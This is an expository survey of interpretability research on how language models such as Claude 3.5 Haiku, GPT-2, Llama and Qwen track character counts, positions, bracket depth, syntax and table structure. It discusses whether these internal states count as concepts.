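To tell 41 characters from 42 reliably, the model needs a gap between their vectors that is larger than the noise. If 150 such gaps lie along a straight line, the vector for 150 has to be much longer than the vector for 1. Transformers handle this poorly, partly because they rescale vectors to a standard size between layers, which squeezes the long ones back together. On a curve that bends through several dimensions, all the vectors can have similar lengths and still point in different directions.

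The other problem is comparing the count with the width. An attention head compares two vectors by taking their dot product, multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If the count and the width were single numbers, the head could get only some multiple of their product. For a count of 42 and a width of 50, the product is 2,100. For a count of 42 and a width of 120, it is 5,040, although that line is nowhere near full. The product grows with either number, so it doesn't show when the two are close.

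A simplified version with a circle shows how a curve avoids this problem. Suppose the model places a count of *c* at the angle *cθ* on a circle, as the point (cos *cθ*, sin *cθ*), and a width of *w* at the angle *wθ*. The dot product of the two points is cos((*w* − *c*)*θ*), which depends only on the difference between width and count and is largest when they are equal. If the head first rotates the count by a further 8*θ*, the dot product is largest when 8 characters remain.

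A single circle would still be too crowded, since 150 counts spaced around it would be only 2.4 degrees apart. Extra dimensions let the curve bend more sharply, so nearby counts separate faster. But some distant counts also become slightly similar again, which gives the curve its ripples. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced the ripples in a simulation without text. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and had each one attract its closest neighbours in the sequence and repel the rest.

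This weakens the argument for the concept view based on the similarity between the count's curve and the curves for colours and years. If almost any ordered quantity forms this kind of curve when represented in only a few dimensions, we can learn from the similarity how the model stores these things, but very little about what it can do with them.

### Sensing the edge of the line

The model represents the line width on a separate curve. At each line break, it estimates the length of the line that just ended, partly using different attention heads from those that estimate the current count. Other heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, then compare the current count with the widths stored at earlier line breaks.

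In the residual stream, a count of 42 is most similar to a width of 42, but not by much. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, stays below about 0.25. A boundary head rotates one curve against the other so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width (with a similarity close to 1). The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full. Because the head rotates the whole curve, this works for any width. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such alignment.

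Haiku uses sets of about three boundary heads to track how many characters remain in a line. A single head isn't enough, because it can give similar outputs for different numbers, as the first one the researchers examined did with 5 characters remaining and with 17. Each head in a set has a different offset, and their outputs add up to a distinct signal for each number of characters remaining. The researchers compare this to stereoscopic vision, in which two slightly different views give an impression of depth.

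### Whether the next word fits

About a third of the way through the network, some features become active near the edge of the line, whatever the next word is. Later layers combine this signal with the model's prediction of the next word. In the aluminum example, the most influential feature becomes active only when the next word would overrun the line. Its two largest inputs were a feature that detects the approaching edge and a feature that promotes the word "aluminum". Its output makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Other features do the opposite, making a line break less likely when the next word just fits.

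Near the end of the network, the model represents the characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, like the two axes of a graph. A straight line across this graph separates words that fit from words that don't. With 8 characters remaining, " tin" fits with 4 to spare, while " aluminum" is 1 too long.

On real text, such a boundary achieved an AUC of 0.91. This means that, given one place where a line break was due and one where it wasn't, the boundary ranks them correctly 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some errors occur because Haiku predicted the wrong next word, and others because the test used only three dimensions.

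An ideal model would add up the probabilities of all the words too long to fit and assign the total to a line break. Haiku doesn't seem to do this, and may rely mainly on the length of the most likely word. The study leaves open how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines and how it handles words made of several tokens.

### Changing the count

Experiments that deleted and overwrote the count gave evidence that the model uses it, and that the activations don't just contain it. To delete it, Gurnee and colleagues removed the main directions of the count's curve at one early layer. This did much more damage than removing the same number of random directions.

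They overwrote the count in the aluminum passage at three early layers and at the last two words, keeping the count at "also" 6 below the count at "called" so the two stayed consistent. Changing only the curve's six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. Changing the model's later estimate of the characters remaining had the same kind of effect.

Deleting a set of directions can also remove unrelated information that shares them. The researchers think this is unlikely here because the count is active at almost every token, which leaves little room in those directions for anything else. Predictions elsewhere hardly got worse, which supports their view.

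The count seems to have a narrow role, but Haiku uses line length for at least one other purpose. Some of its features record how many characters were still free when a line ended. If a line stopped 7 characters short of the limit, the next word probably didn't fit, so it is probably at least about 7 characters long. These features help the model predict the first word of the next line. This use still concerns layout, but it affects which word the model writes as well as where the line breaks.

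### Other separators and other countdowns

A boundary head computes how close the edge is and copies whatever marks the edge, but these two operations are separate. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the same method works with other separators, such as double line breaks or the vertical bars in a table. They mention this only in a footnote, but a later study found much wider reuse in another model.

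In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They asked it for sentences of a given length that end in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". The model almost always got the length exactly right for sentences of up to 10 words, and at 24 words it was typically off by less than four words.

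The researchers then took the activations that carried the requested length in a prompt for a shorter sentence and copied them into a prompt for a longer one. This made the model much more likely to produce the final word at the shorter length. Three attention heads in one layer read the requested length, and their combined output grows as the sentence approaches that length.

The same heads also work when the prompt doesn't state a length. If a prompt contains two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third will be the same length. It stores the length at the mark that closes each string. When the researchers replaced the activations at those marks with activations from shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end earlier. The curves for position and target length align much as they do in Haiku.

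To find out where else the model uses these heads, Dunefsky and colleagues built probes from their output and ran them on 10,000 samples of text and 5,000 chats. The probes responded towards the end of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences, SHA-256 hashes (64-character codes used to identify data) and cells in plain-text tables. They also responded throughout a haiku. The researchers picked these examples by hand and didn't intervene on them, so the examples are weaker evidence than the experiments with sentences and strings.

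These results make a length tracker's role look less narrow than the deletion experiment in Haiku suggests. But Llama isn't reusing a character count in every case, because the sentence task is about words. When the researchers matched target lengths across tasks, the lengths were proportional but not equal, as if the heads converted them into a common unit, perhaps tokens. The model may be reusing something closer to the remaining length than to a specific character count.

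This partly supports the concept view. Beckmann and Queloz look for a single representation that unifies many different appearances of one thing and then drives behaviour. A representation of "nearly finished" that applies to a tweet, a table cell and a twelve-word sentence fits that description better than a count that works only for lines. However, all of these uses concern when to stop writing something. The study doesn't show that the model also uses this representation for lengths that don't affect its next few words.

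### The count in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) repeated parts of the Haiku study on public models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a line break where one was due. They also trained linear probes on several of the models to read the character count. The GPT-2 accuracies below cover several model sizes, but the GPT-2 probe result covers only one.

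| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% | 0.363 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 |

Model size alone doesn't explain the differences. The largest GPT-2 model scored only 19.7%, far below the much smaller Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data matter more, especially the amount of fixed-width text.

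A probe can read the count slightly better from the smaller of the two Pythia models, yet the larger one predicts line breaks far more often. Something other than the count must explain the gap. The smaller model may be worse at working out the width or the next word, or it may carry the count but make little use of it. Probing can't distinguish these explanations, and the replication included no interventions.

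In most of the stronger models, as in Haiku, the count lies on a smooth curve and features respond to overlapping ranges. The curve needs fewer dimensions than in Haiku, and three capture at least 93.9% of the variation in every model except GPT-2. It is also clearest somewhat later in the network, most often between layers 3 and 6.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, ran the missing interventions on one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how many characters separated the model's first predicted line break from the correct position. When they deleted the three main directions of the count's curve, the average error at a line width of 150 rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Deleting three random directions made no difference. So at least two models from different companies use their counts.

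They also tried to improve the count by training a small add-on to move the model's counts closer to a mathematically ideal spiral. Although this training never rewarded correct line-break predictions, the model's average error over all widths up to 300 fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on line breaks brought it down to 4.6.

This comes close to Millière and Buckner's proposed check for misrepresentation, in which a researcher corrects a faulty internal state and sees whether the mistake goes away. But when Todd and colleagues copied only the improved spiral into the original model, the error fell only slightly, from 13.5 to 12.9. Most of the benefit came from other changes that the training caused.

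The three directions that defined the ideal spiral came from probes trained to read the count. Deleting them had surprisingly little effect at widths up to 150, whereas deleting the three main directions of the model's own curve roughly tripled the error. A probe can evidently find directions that track the count well but aren't the ones the model mainly relies on. Anyone who claims that a particular internal state *is* the model's concept of line length must therefore be careful about which state they mean.

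The spiral training also lowered the model's scores on general knowledge and arithmetic tests by about 3 percentage points each, while ordinary training on line breaks hardly changed them. The count may be less isolated from the rest of the model than the deletion result in Haiku suggests, or the training may just have disturbed something nearby.

### How the curve forms in training

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (2026), Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in artificial text with one fixed width. At a certain point in training, the counting curve emerged abruptly, and the model began predicting line breaks accurately at the same time.

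Deleting the count's directions had no effect early in training but did more and more damage as the curve took shape. The change also left traces in the model's weights typical of escaping a saddle point, where training stalls because the error falls only in a few hard-to-find directions. The change came later when the initial weights were smaller.

This helps show what the state represents. If training gives internal states their functions by selecting them for what they do, as Mollo and Millière argue, then the curve's function in this small model is to place line breaks, since it became useful for that as it formed. But Chaudhari's model had nothing else to learn. In a model trained on most of the internet, the count might later become useful for other things, and his experiment can't show whether it does.

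### Combining, reporting and being told

The count clearly passes the first of the five tests, which is whether the system uses it. The evidence on generality is good but incomplete. Haiku's count works at every line width from 15 to 150 characters, and several families of models have line counters. But the main experiments used prose, and nobody has checked whether a count of 42 takes the same form in source code or in a letter written in French. Some of Haiku's character-count features also respond mainly on wide lines, or mainly near the edge, so the count isn't completely independent of line width.

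The test of combination is harder to judge. Haiku can systematically combine any count with any width to get a sensible estimate of the space left on the line. But Evans would also want a single representation of "42 characters long" to apply to this line, the previous line or a subject heading.

Haiku represents the length of the previous line on a different curve from the one it uses for the current line, and the two vectors for 42 characters point in largely different directions. This looks more like two separate measurements than one concept applied to two lines. The boundary heads bring the curves together, so the model can compare the two lengths, and a defender of the concept view could cite this as evidence of a shared concept. But so far there is evidence of the comparison only inside those heads, which detect the edge of the line. Comparison alone is also weak evidence of a concept,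 since a thermostat compares the actual temperature with the one on the dial.

These experiments don't show whether Haiku can report its count. Gurnee and colleagues asked it some explicit questions about length while studying character strings that act like visual illusions, but they didn't overwrite the count to see whether Haiku's answers changed to match.

The work on Llama shows that a written instruction can set a *target* length. If a user asks for ten words, the countdown ends at a different point. By contrast, talking to a person can't adjust the mechanism that works out the distance between their ears. The target length is different from the count, though, and no one has yet tested whether telling a model about an unseen label at the start of the line would change its count.

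## Position counters and nesting-depth trackers in other networks

Claude 3.5 Haiku has to compute its character count from the text, and experiments show that it uses the result. Other bookkeeping variables often lack one of these properties. Some models receive each token's position as part of the input, and a probe can find nesting depth in a network that may make little use of it.

### Token position

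GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, gets each token's position from a table with 1,024 rows, one for each possible position. In the smallest version of the model, each row has 768 numbers, which the model adds to the token's vector. Training sets these numbers, but the model doesn't have to count, because the software looks up row 517 for token 517.

Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, plotted these rows and found that they form a helix, with three dimensions capturing 90% of the variation. Eight of the nine GPT-2 models that Yedidia checked have a clear helix. A human engineer might have used one entry of the vector for position and set it to 0, 1, 2 and so on, which would put all the positions on a straight line. Gibson (2025) found that the vectors have fairly similar lengths after the first 100 positions, which may help the model cope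 with the rescaling between layers. Haiku's character count probably lies on a curve for much the same reason. Both a lookup table and a calculation can produce this kind of curve, so the shape alone doesn't show that a model has counted anything.

Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, examined a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2's activations just after the model adds the token and position embeddings. Only about 50 of its roughly 24,000 features respond to position, and these hardly overlap with the features for particular tokens. The first few positions have their own features, while later positions share features. Chughtai and Lau don't expect positional and token features to stay separate in later layers, where attention mixes the two kinds of information.

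Some neurons deeper in a network also respond to position. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, recorded which neurons were active at each of 2,048 positions in Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and source code. They used Meta's OPT models, which also have a position table. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons together cover all the positions, each active over its own ranges regardless of the text. The largest models have no such neurons and rely on coarser ones, such as neurons active only before or after a certain point. Voita and colleagues suspect that stronger models use something more meaningful than exact position.

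A small model trained without a position table still developed neurons that mark whether a token comes before or after some point, though not the more precise kind. This is possible because each token in such a model can read only from itself and earlier tokens, so the amount of text it can read gives a clue to its position. The architecture supplies exact position in GPT-2 and OPT, but a network can learn rough position without a table. Most newer models have replaced the table with methods that build the distance between two tokens into the attention calculation, so GPT-2's helix is mainly of historical interest.

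None of this work deletes or changes the position signal to see how the output changes. Models surely use position somehow, since word order matters, but we don't know what any of these neurons contributes. Exact token position is also peculiar to the network, because the tokenizer sets the boundaries between tokens and nobody reading a page thinks of a word as token 517. "Near the beginning" is a more familiar idea, and the coarser neurons in larger models may represent something like it.

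### Counters in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks, which were standard before transformers, read text one piece at a time and carry a memory forward. They have no position table, so they have to learn any counter they use. Karpathy and colleagues found their line-length and quotation cells by looking at activations. Other cells were active inside comments, or inside the parentheses that follow "if" in source code. The researchers didn't change the cells, but their best network beat a simpler model that predicts each character from the previous 20, especially on special characters that depend on distant text. This suggests that the network was carrying information over long distances, plausibly in these cells.

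Later work used artificial languages, where the right answer is always clear. *LSTMVis* (2016) describes a recurrent network trained on parentheses nested at most four deep. Several of its memory cells appeared to track the nesting level. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) found that such networks could handle one type of bracket by counting, and could keep six separate counts when six types were freely interleaved. The networks failed when two types had to nest properly inside each other.

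Depth alone isn't enough for that last task. Two brackets are open after both "([" and "[(", but the next closing bracket must be square in the first case and round in the second. The network has to store which brackets are open and in what order. Programmers call this kind of memory a stack, and nesting depth is the number of brackets on it.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) summarises what theorists have proved about tracking nested brackets. Hahn showed in 2020 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and attention heads can't handle brackets nested without limit. If the nesting has a maximum depth *m* and there are *k* types of bracket, Hewitt and colleagues showed that a recurrent network needs memory proportional to *m* log *k*, roughly enough to store the type of every open bracket. Yao and colleagues found a transformer design that needs memory proportional only to log *k*.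 A transformer needs less memory because it can look back at the brackets themselves, so it may not need to carry the whole stack of open brackets forward.

### Counting brackets or finding the right one

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested whether small transformers use nesting depth when they close brackets. The models had two layers with one attention head each, and in the basic task they learned to continue strings with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. They chose the right closing bracket at least 98.2% of the time, even when the matching opening bracket was 10 or more positions back.

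A probe could read depth off these models moderately well, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth. But in versions trained on harder strings, deleting the directions the probe found didn't lower accuracy. Sharma and colleagues then stopped the second layer's attention head from reading the matching opening bracket. Accuracy on distant pairs fell by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a randomly chosen token. The models appear to close a bracket by finding the matching opening bracket and reading its type.

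The attention head might still use depth to find the matching bracket. The probes read the output of the final layer, so if Sharma and colleagues also deleted the probes' directions there, the deletion came too late to affect the head. In another test, they removed these directions from the vectors that the head compares to determine where it attends. The share of attention on the correct bracket, normally about 98%, fell by around 80 percentage points. They conclude that the head probably uses depth, even though later computations don't require it.

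Jiang gives a more general reason to distrust a deletion that has no effect. After deleting the one direction that a probe had found in a transformer trained on brackets, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left, and it could be used to recover depth as perfectly as the first. A network that stores depth twice would give this result, because the deletion removes only one copy. Large effects can also mislead, since the same deletion reduced the transformer's accuracy by nearly a third even though the information was still there. This is one reason to give more weight to the experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues overwrote Haiku's count than to the one in which they deleted it.

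Jiang then repeated the process, finding and deleting one direction after another. Deleting 32 of the transformer's 128 dimensions this way removed 83% of its above-chance accuracy, while deleting 32 random directions removed 4%. The apparent contradiction with Sharma and colleagues' result probably comes from the difference in tasks. Jiang's models had to output the current depth after each bracket, so it makes sense that they relied on depth. Sharma and colleagues trained their models to choose the right type of bracket, which depth doesn't determine.

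Depth is also easy for a probe to find, because it equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets. A probe can read it off any network that keeps rough totals of both, but the probe may be doing the subtraction itself, even if the network never computes depth.

### Nested code in larger models

Larger models don't seem to close brackets with a single counter either. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) gave seven models with up to 7 billion parameters unfinished lines of Python such as "print(str(str(123", which needs three closing parentheses. These models have a separate token for each run of one to four closing parentheses, so they must predict the right one in a single step. They were always right when the answer was one or two parentheses. Most did badly on three and four, and the GPT-2 models never got four right.

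Rai and colleagues looked for the attention heads and neurons that push the output towards the right answer. In CodeLlama-7b, a Meta model for writing code, 27 of the 1,024 heads were reliable for only one of the four answers, and one head was reliable for all four. That head attends mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open. On its own, it would answer more accurately than the whole model, which averages 96% accuracy. Many of the other heads and neurons add noise, often by raising the probability of several answers at once.

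When the researchers strengthened the most reliable heads and neurons, accuracy rose from 0% to around 100% in some models. These parts therefore influence the output, but each looks more like a partial detector than a measure of depth. An earlier study, *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025), found that CodeLlama-7b was less accurate with three closing parentheses than with four. If the model used a counter that simply became less reliable with depth, it should have been less accurate with four.

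These results make it hard to say which state would be the model's concept of depth. A clean depth variable may exist earlier in the network, since Rai and colleagues examined only the parts that act directly on the output. The small sparse transformer that Gao and colleagues studied uses a state close to nesting depth to close lists. For a larger model, though, a defender of the concept view would have to find the state that represents "three open" before testing whether it recombines with anything.

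Real code is a poor test of deep nesting. Jiang labelled each token in 2,000 Python samples with the number of open brackets, and only 7 of the 16 possible values occurred. A probe can therefore score well by getting the shallow cases right. Giving every depth equal weight lowered accuracy by up to 55 percentage points.

### Clauses inside clauses

Linguists often draw a sentence as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "the cat that the dog chased slept", which has one clause inside another, the main verb "slept" is the root. "Cat" depends on "slept", "chased" on "cat", and "dog" on "chased". A word's parse depth is the number of links between it and the root, so "cat" has a depth of 1 and "dog" a depth of 3.

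Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for this number in ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018. Their probe learns a single matrix *B* that has to work for every word in every sentence. If *hᵢ* is the model's vector for word *i*, training adjusts *B* so that

‖*Bhᵢ*‖² ≈ the parse depth of word *i*.

Multiplying the vector for "dog" by *B*, squaring each entry of the result and adding up the squares should give about 3. A second version of the probe does the same with the difference between two words' vectors to estimate how many links separate them.

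Hewitt and Manning's probe put the words of a sentence in nearly the right order of depth in the parse tree. For the larger version of BERT, the rank correlation was up to 0.89, and the probe identified the root about 90% of the time. But when Hewitt and Manning replaced ELMo's trained layers with a random one, the correlation was still 0.75, and the probe identified the root 64% of the time. Evidently, a fair amount of the order can be recovered without any learned grammar.

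Parse depth differs from the number of open clauses. The second "the" in the example has a depth of 4 because it depends on "dog", although it opens no clause. BERT and ELMo use the words on both sides of each word, so the depth they encode needn't be a running count like the one a model needs to generate text. Hewitt and Manning didn't test whether either model uses this depth information.

Researchers have since applied the method to large language models. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a version that also recovers the direction and grammatical label of each link. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) checked whether a probe found the critical link in a sentence and whether the model preferred that sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. For most models, the two results disagreed in about 40% to 60% of cases, so the probe was a poor guide to which sentence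 the model preferred.

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, tested 13 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families with questions like these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In all three questions, a single link joins the word for the eater to the verb. But the probe placed "him" and "eat" further apart in the second question than the matching words in the first, and "he" and "ate" closer together in the third. All 13 models showed this pattern in most of their layers. Chen and Chin think the models encode the boundaries between clauses, which the trees used to train the probe don't mark.

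Chen and Chin also replaced the internal state for the main verb, such as "think", with the state for a verb that takes a different kind of clause, and left the following words unchanged. In 8 of the 13 models, this moved two of the measured distances in opposite directions, as their account predicts. The information about clauses therefore affects later internal states, but they leave open whether it affects what the models write.

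Stich gave grammar as one example of information that guides people without being among their beliefs. People can name clauses, but they handle nested ones long before a teacher tells them what a clause is, and learning the word probably doesn't replace whatever they were using before. So finding clause structure in a model doesn't show that the model has the concept of a clause, even if its behaviour depends on it.

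### Rows and columns

Gurnee and colleagues also found features for rows and columns in text tables that use vertical bars to separate cells. In a set of 20 artificial tables, some features responded to a particular row and others to a particular column. In larger tables, the directions that probes learned for successive rows or columns lie along a rippling curve like the one for character counts. This information would help predict the next cell, for instance whether it should contain a word or a number. But Gurnee and colleagues found these features from activations and probes, and report no experiment that changed them.

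People think about tables in terms of rows and columns, and "the third column" is an ordinary phrase. The separate features for rows and columns might also let a model represent any combination of the two, as a person does when finding a cell from its row and column. That would be a modest kind of recombination, and Evans would want more, such as a representation of "third column" that the model could also use when a user describes a table without showing it.

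### Where each view fits best

| Variable | How the model gets it | Evidence that the model uses it | Would a person name it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact token position | From a table in GPT-2 and OPT | No direct test | No |
| Rough position in the text | Can learn it without a table | No direct test | Yes |
| Character count | Works it out | Overwriting it changes line breaks | Yes |
| Line and quotation counters in recurrent networks | Works them out | Only observed | Yes |
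| Bracket depth | Works it out | Strong if the task is to state depth, otherwise mixed | Yes |
| Location of the matching bracket | Finds it with attention | Blocking it ruins accuracy | Yes |
| Parse depth | Learns it | Only decoded | Mostly linguists |
| Clause type | Learns it | Changes later states, effect on output unknown | Mostly linguists |
| Table row and column | Works them out | Only decoded | Yes |

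The machinery view is most convincing for exact token position. Beckmann and Queloz's generous test requires a concept to unify many appearances of one thing. Even that test gives little reason to call row 517 of a position lookup table a concept, because the table supplies the same vector every time and the model has nothing to unify. Table columns are a better case for the concept view, because a model has to recognise the third column across tables with quite different contents. But the evidence that models use their column features is much weaker than the evidence that they use the character count. Fewer people would think to mention the character count than the columns when describing a page.

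## Whether counts reach the model's explicit answers

A model could use a character count to decide where a line ends and still be unable to report the line's length. Stich made access one of the two marks of belief, so it matters whether the model also uses the count to answer questions about length. Researchers have come closest to testing this with a trick that makes a model misjudge a piece of text.

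### An illusion of length

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter than it is. Gurnee and colleagues tried to induce a similar error in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They examined what else the attention heads that matter for counting do in ordinary text. Some of these heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in git diffs, which are records of changes to source code, they sometimes attended to the string "@@" instead. This string separates parts of a diff, so it can make sense to start counting there.

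The researchers then inserted "@@" into the passage about aluminum, where it means nothing, without changing the length of the line. The heads now attended to "@@" as well as to the line break. The insertion substantially lowered the probability Haiku gave to a line break, which was 0.79 in the original passage.

To check whether any odd string would have done the same, Gurnee and colleagues inserted 180 different pairs of characters in the same places, half of them the same character twice. Most pairs had a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the most likely next token. A few disrupted the prediction much more, and most of these came from code or marked a boundary, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". The pairs that received the most attention from the counting heads also tended to disrupt the prediction most.

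The illusion also affects Haiku's answers to explicit questions about length. When Gurnee and colleagues asked it which of two pieces of text was shorter, adding "@@" to one of them changed the answer, regardless of the order of the options. Haiku seemed to measure only the part after the marker. If that part was longer than the other option, Haiku picked the other option as shorter.

### What the shared mistake shows

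This is the best evidence so far for the concept view. If Haiku estimated length by a separate route, such as retrieving the spelling of each word, a stray code marker shouldn't make its estimate shorter. Since the same marker disrupts both the line break and the stated answer, they probably have a common source. The line-breaking experiments had shown Haiku comparing lengths only to find the edge of a line, but the explicit question has nothing to do with layout.

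A defender of the machinery view could reply that subdoxastic states also affect what people say, as when pupil size influenced men's ratings of attractiveness in Hess's experiment. But those men were rating attractiveness, not pupil size, whereas Haiku's answer is about length, which the distorted state also seems to represent. The illusion is therefore better evidence of access than a change in the ratings would be.

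It still isn't proof, because "@@" changes the text, and every part of the network can respond to that change. Haiku might treat whatever comes before the marker as a label that isn't part of the text to be compared, and so give the same answers without using a count. Gurnee and colleagues linked the distracted heads to the line break, but they didn't overwrite the count while Haiku was answering the explicit question.

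It is also unclear which state the marker distorts. The heads that look from one line break to another measure the lengths of finished lines, which Haiku tracks separately from the running count. The explicit answer may depend on those lengths and not on the running count.

Picking the shorter of two texts doesn't require knowing how long either one is, just as you can see that one stick is shorter than another without knowing the length of either in centimetres. The illusion is consistent with Haiku having something like the "numerical-ish" concepts that some philosophers attribute to pigeons, but it doesn't show that Haiku can use a representation of "42 characters".

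### Letter counts that don't reach the answer

Other researchers have asked models to count the letters in a word or the words in a list. These counts are less useful for a model to track than the length of a line, but the experiments show that a probe can often read the correct count from a model that answers incorrectly.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) had twelve open models complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%. The base versions scored close to that, and the versions trained to follow instructions scored around 40%. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" whatever the word was, while Llama models spread their answers about evenly. The twelve models have at most 9 billion parameters and had to answer immediately, without spelling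 the word out first, so their scores are weak evidence of what the leading models can do.

The probes were far more accurate than the models' answers. In Qwen2.5-3B, they could read how often a letter occurs in a single token with over 90% accuracy in the early layers, and the count for the whole word with over 80% accuracy at the word's last token. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, accuracy was consistently below 80%. When the model gave the wrong answer, the correct count could still be read from earlier layers.

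Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to find where the answer went wrong. This method converts a state from the middle of the network into next-token probabilities as if the network ended there. The last two layers of Qwen2.5-3B widened the gap between the model's wrong answer and the right one by about 21 percentage points. In Llama-3.2-3B, the final multi-layer perceptron widened it by about 7.5 points. The researchers describe these layers as suppressing the correct answer.

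"Suppressing" suggests that the model had the answer and then rejected it. The results are also consistent with the late layers making a default guess because they never learned to use the information stored with the word. A probe learns to read that information from thousands of labelled examples, but the rest of the network may never have been under comparable training pressure to do so.

Garcia's *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. Garcia argues that models represent counts in directions poorly aligned with those the output layer uses to produce digits. Retraining only the output weights for digits raised accuracy to between 60.7% and 100% on four tasks when the model had to choose a digit, but the model still failed every time in ordinary generation. A small add-on to the attention layers raised accuracy there to 83.1%.

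If the add-on taught the model to read a count it already had, then the model could learn to report that count, and the count was not inherently unreportable, the property that troubled Stich most. But the add-on might instead have taught the model a new way to count, in which case we would learn nothing about whether the model could access the old count.

### Ten apples

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how many times "apple" appeared in a list of ten apples. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Yet a probe could read the number of apples almost perfectly (R² above 0.99) from every layer of Llama-3.2-1B after the embedding, including the layer where the wrong answer took over.

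Venkatesh traced the mistakes to multi-layer perceptrons 85–93% of the way through the network. In Llama-3.2-3B, the logit lens showed "10" as the top-ranked number just before one of these perceptrons and "14" just after it. Venkatesh replaced that perceptron's output with its average output for lists of different words. The model then counted lists of 8, 9 and 11 apples correctly, and was off by one for lists of 10, 12 and 15. Something close to the right count was evidently available earlier in the network.

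The evidence from Llama-3.2-1B is weaker. Before the block, the leading number was "12" for every list length tested from 8 to 15, so the block mostly replaced one wrong answer with another. Deleting the block's output never produced the right answer. A probe could read the count, but nothing shows that the count would have become the model's answer.

The probes may not have been reading a count of apples. Venkatesh trained them on just 13 prompts, and each extra apple made the prompt one token longer, so a probe could succeed by reading the position of the last token. There is slight evidence that Qwen2.5-3B also relies on length. When a banana replaced the fifth apple, it still answered 10, the length of the list. If it was reading the length, a bookkeeping variable did reach its answer, but the variable was the length of the list, not the number of apples. Qwen2.5-7B answered 8 to the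 same list, which matches neither number.

Punctuation also affects the answer. Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly for ten apples when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words, but not without them. A person who believes there are ten apples in a list can still say so after someone removes the commas, so the model's access to its count is hard to compare with people's access to their beliefs.

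Such failures may not all have the same explanation. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) found that different model families give different wrong numbers for identical lists, which a general difficulty with long or awkwardly tokenized lists wouldn't predict.

### Facts stored with a word and answers produced on request

A model might answer a question about a word correctly because it had already stored the fact, or because the question led it to work out the answer. Stich made the same distinction between recalling a mother's maiden name and noticing a girl's pupils only after being told to look at her eyes.

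In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) separated the facts a model stores about a word from the information a question adds. They trained probes on 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one condition, the probe read the word's tokens in a sentence with no question, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence." In another, it read the end of a prompt such as "The last letter of the word 'cat' is". They credited a probe only for doing better than a baseline that used simple facts about the word, such as its length or which letters it contains.

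All 16 models stored the first letter, last letter and most frequent letter with the word. About 70% of this information was already in the vector the model looks up for each token, and larger models didn't reliably store more of it.

Asking a question added a second signal, which grew with the size of the model, but only in the later layers. In Qwen3-0.6B, the probe for the last letter beat the baseline by 31 percentage points at the word itself and by 26 at the end of the question. In Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, the margins were 34 points at the word and 43 at the end of the question. About 70% of the effect of asking depended on asking for that particular property. A different question about the word's characters contributed only 8%.

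The stored letter is a bit like the maiden name, and the late signal could be like what the men would have learned by looking again. But Acharya and colleagues can't tell whether the question makes the model do a new calculation, gather information from several tokens, or just put a stored fact into a more readable form. They changed nothing inside the models, so their results don't show that a model uses either signal.

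Word length is the property closest to a character count. The probe for it barely beat the baseline at the word itself, but beat it by 38 points at the end of a question about length, with three examples in the prompt. These models therefore seem to work out a word's length when asked about it.

This seems odd given that Haiku's vector for each token contains information about the token's length. The baseline may partly explain the result, because for this task it included information about which letters a word contains. Those letters largely determine the length of a short word, so a probe could read length fairly well and still not beat the baseline. Even so, the result adds to the worry that a model asked for the length of a line would count again instead of using its running count.

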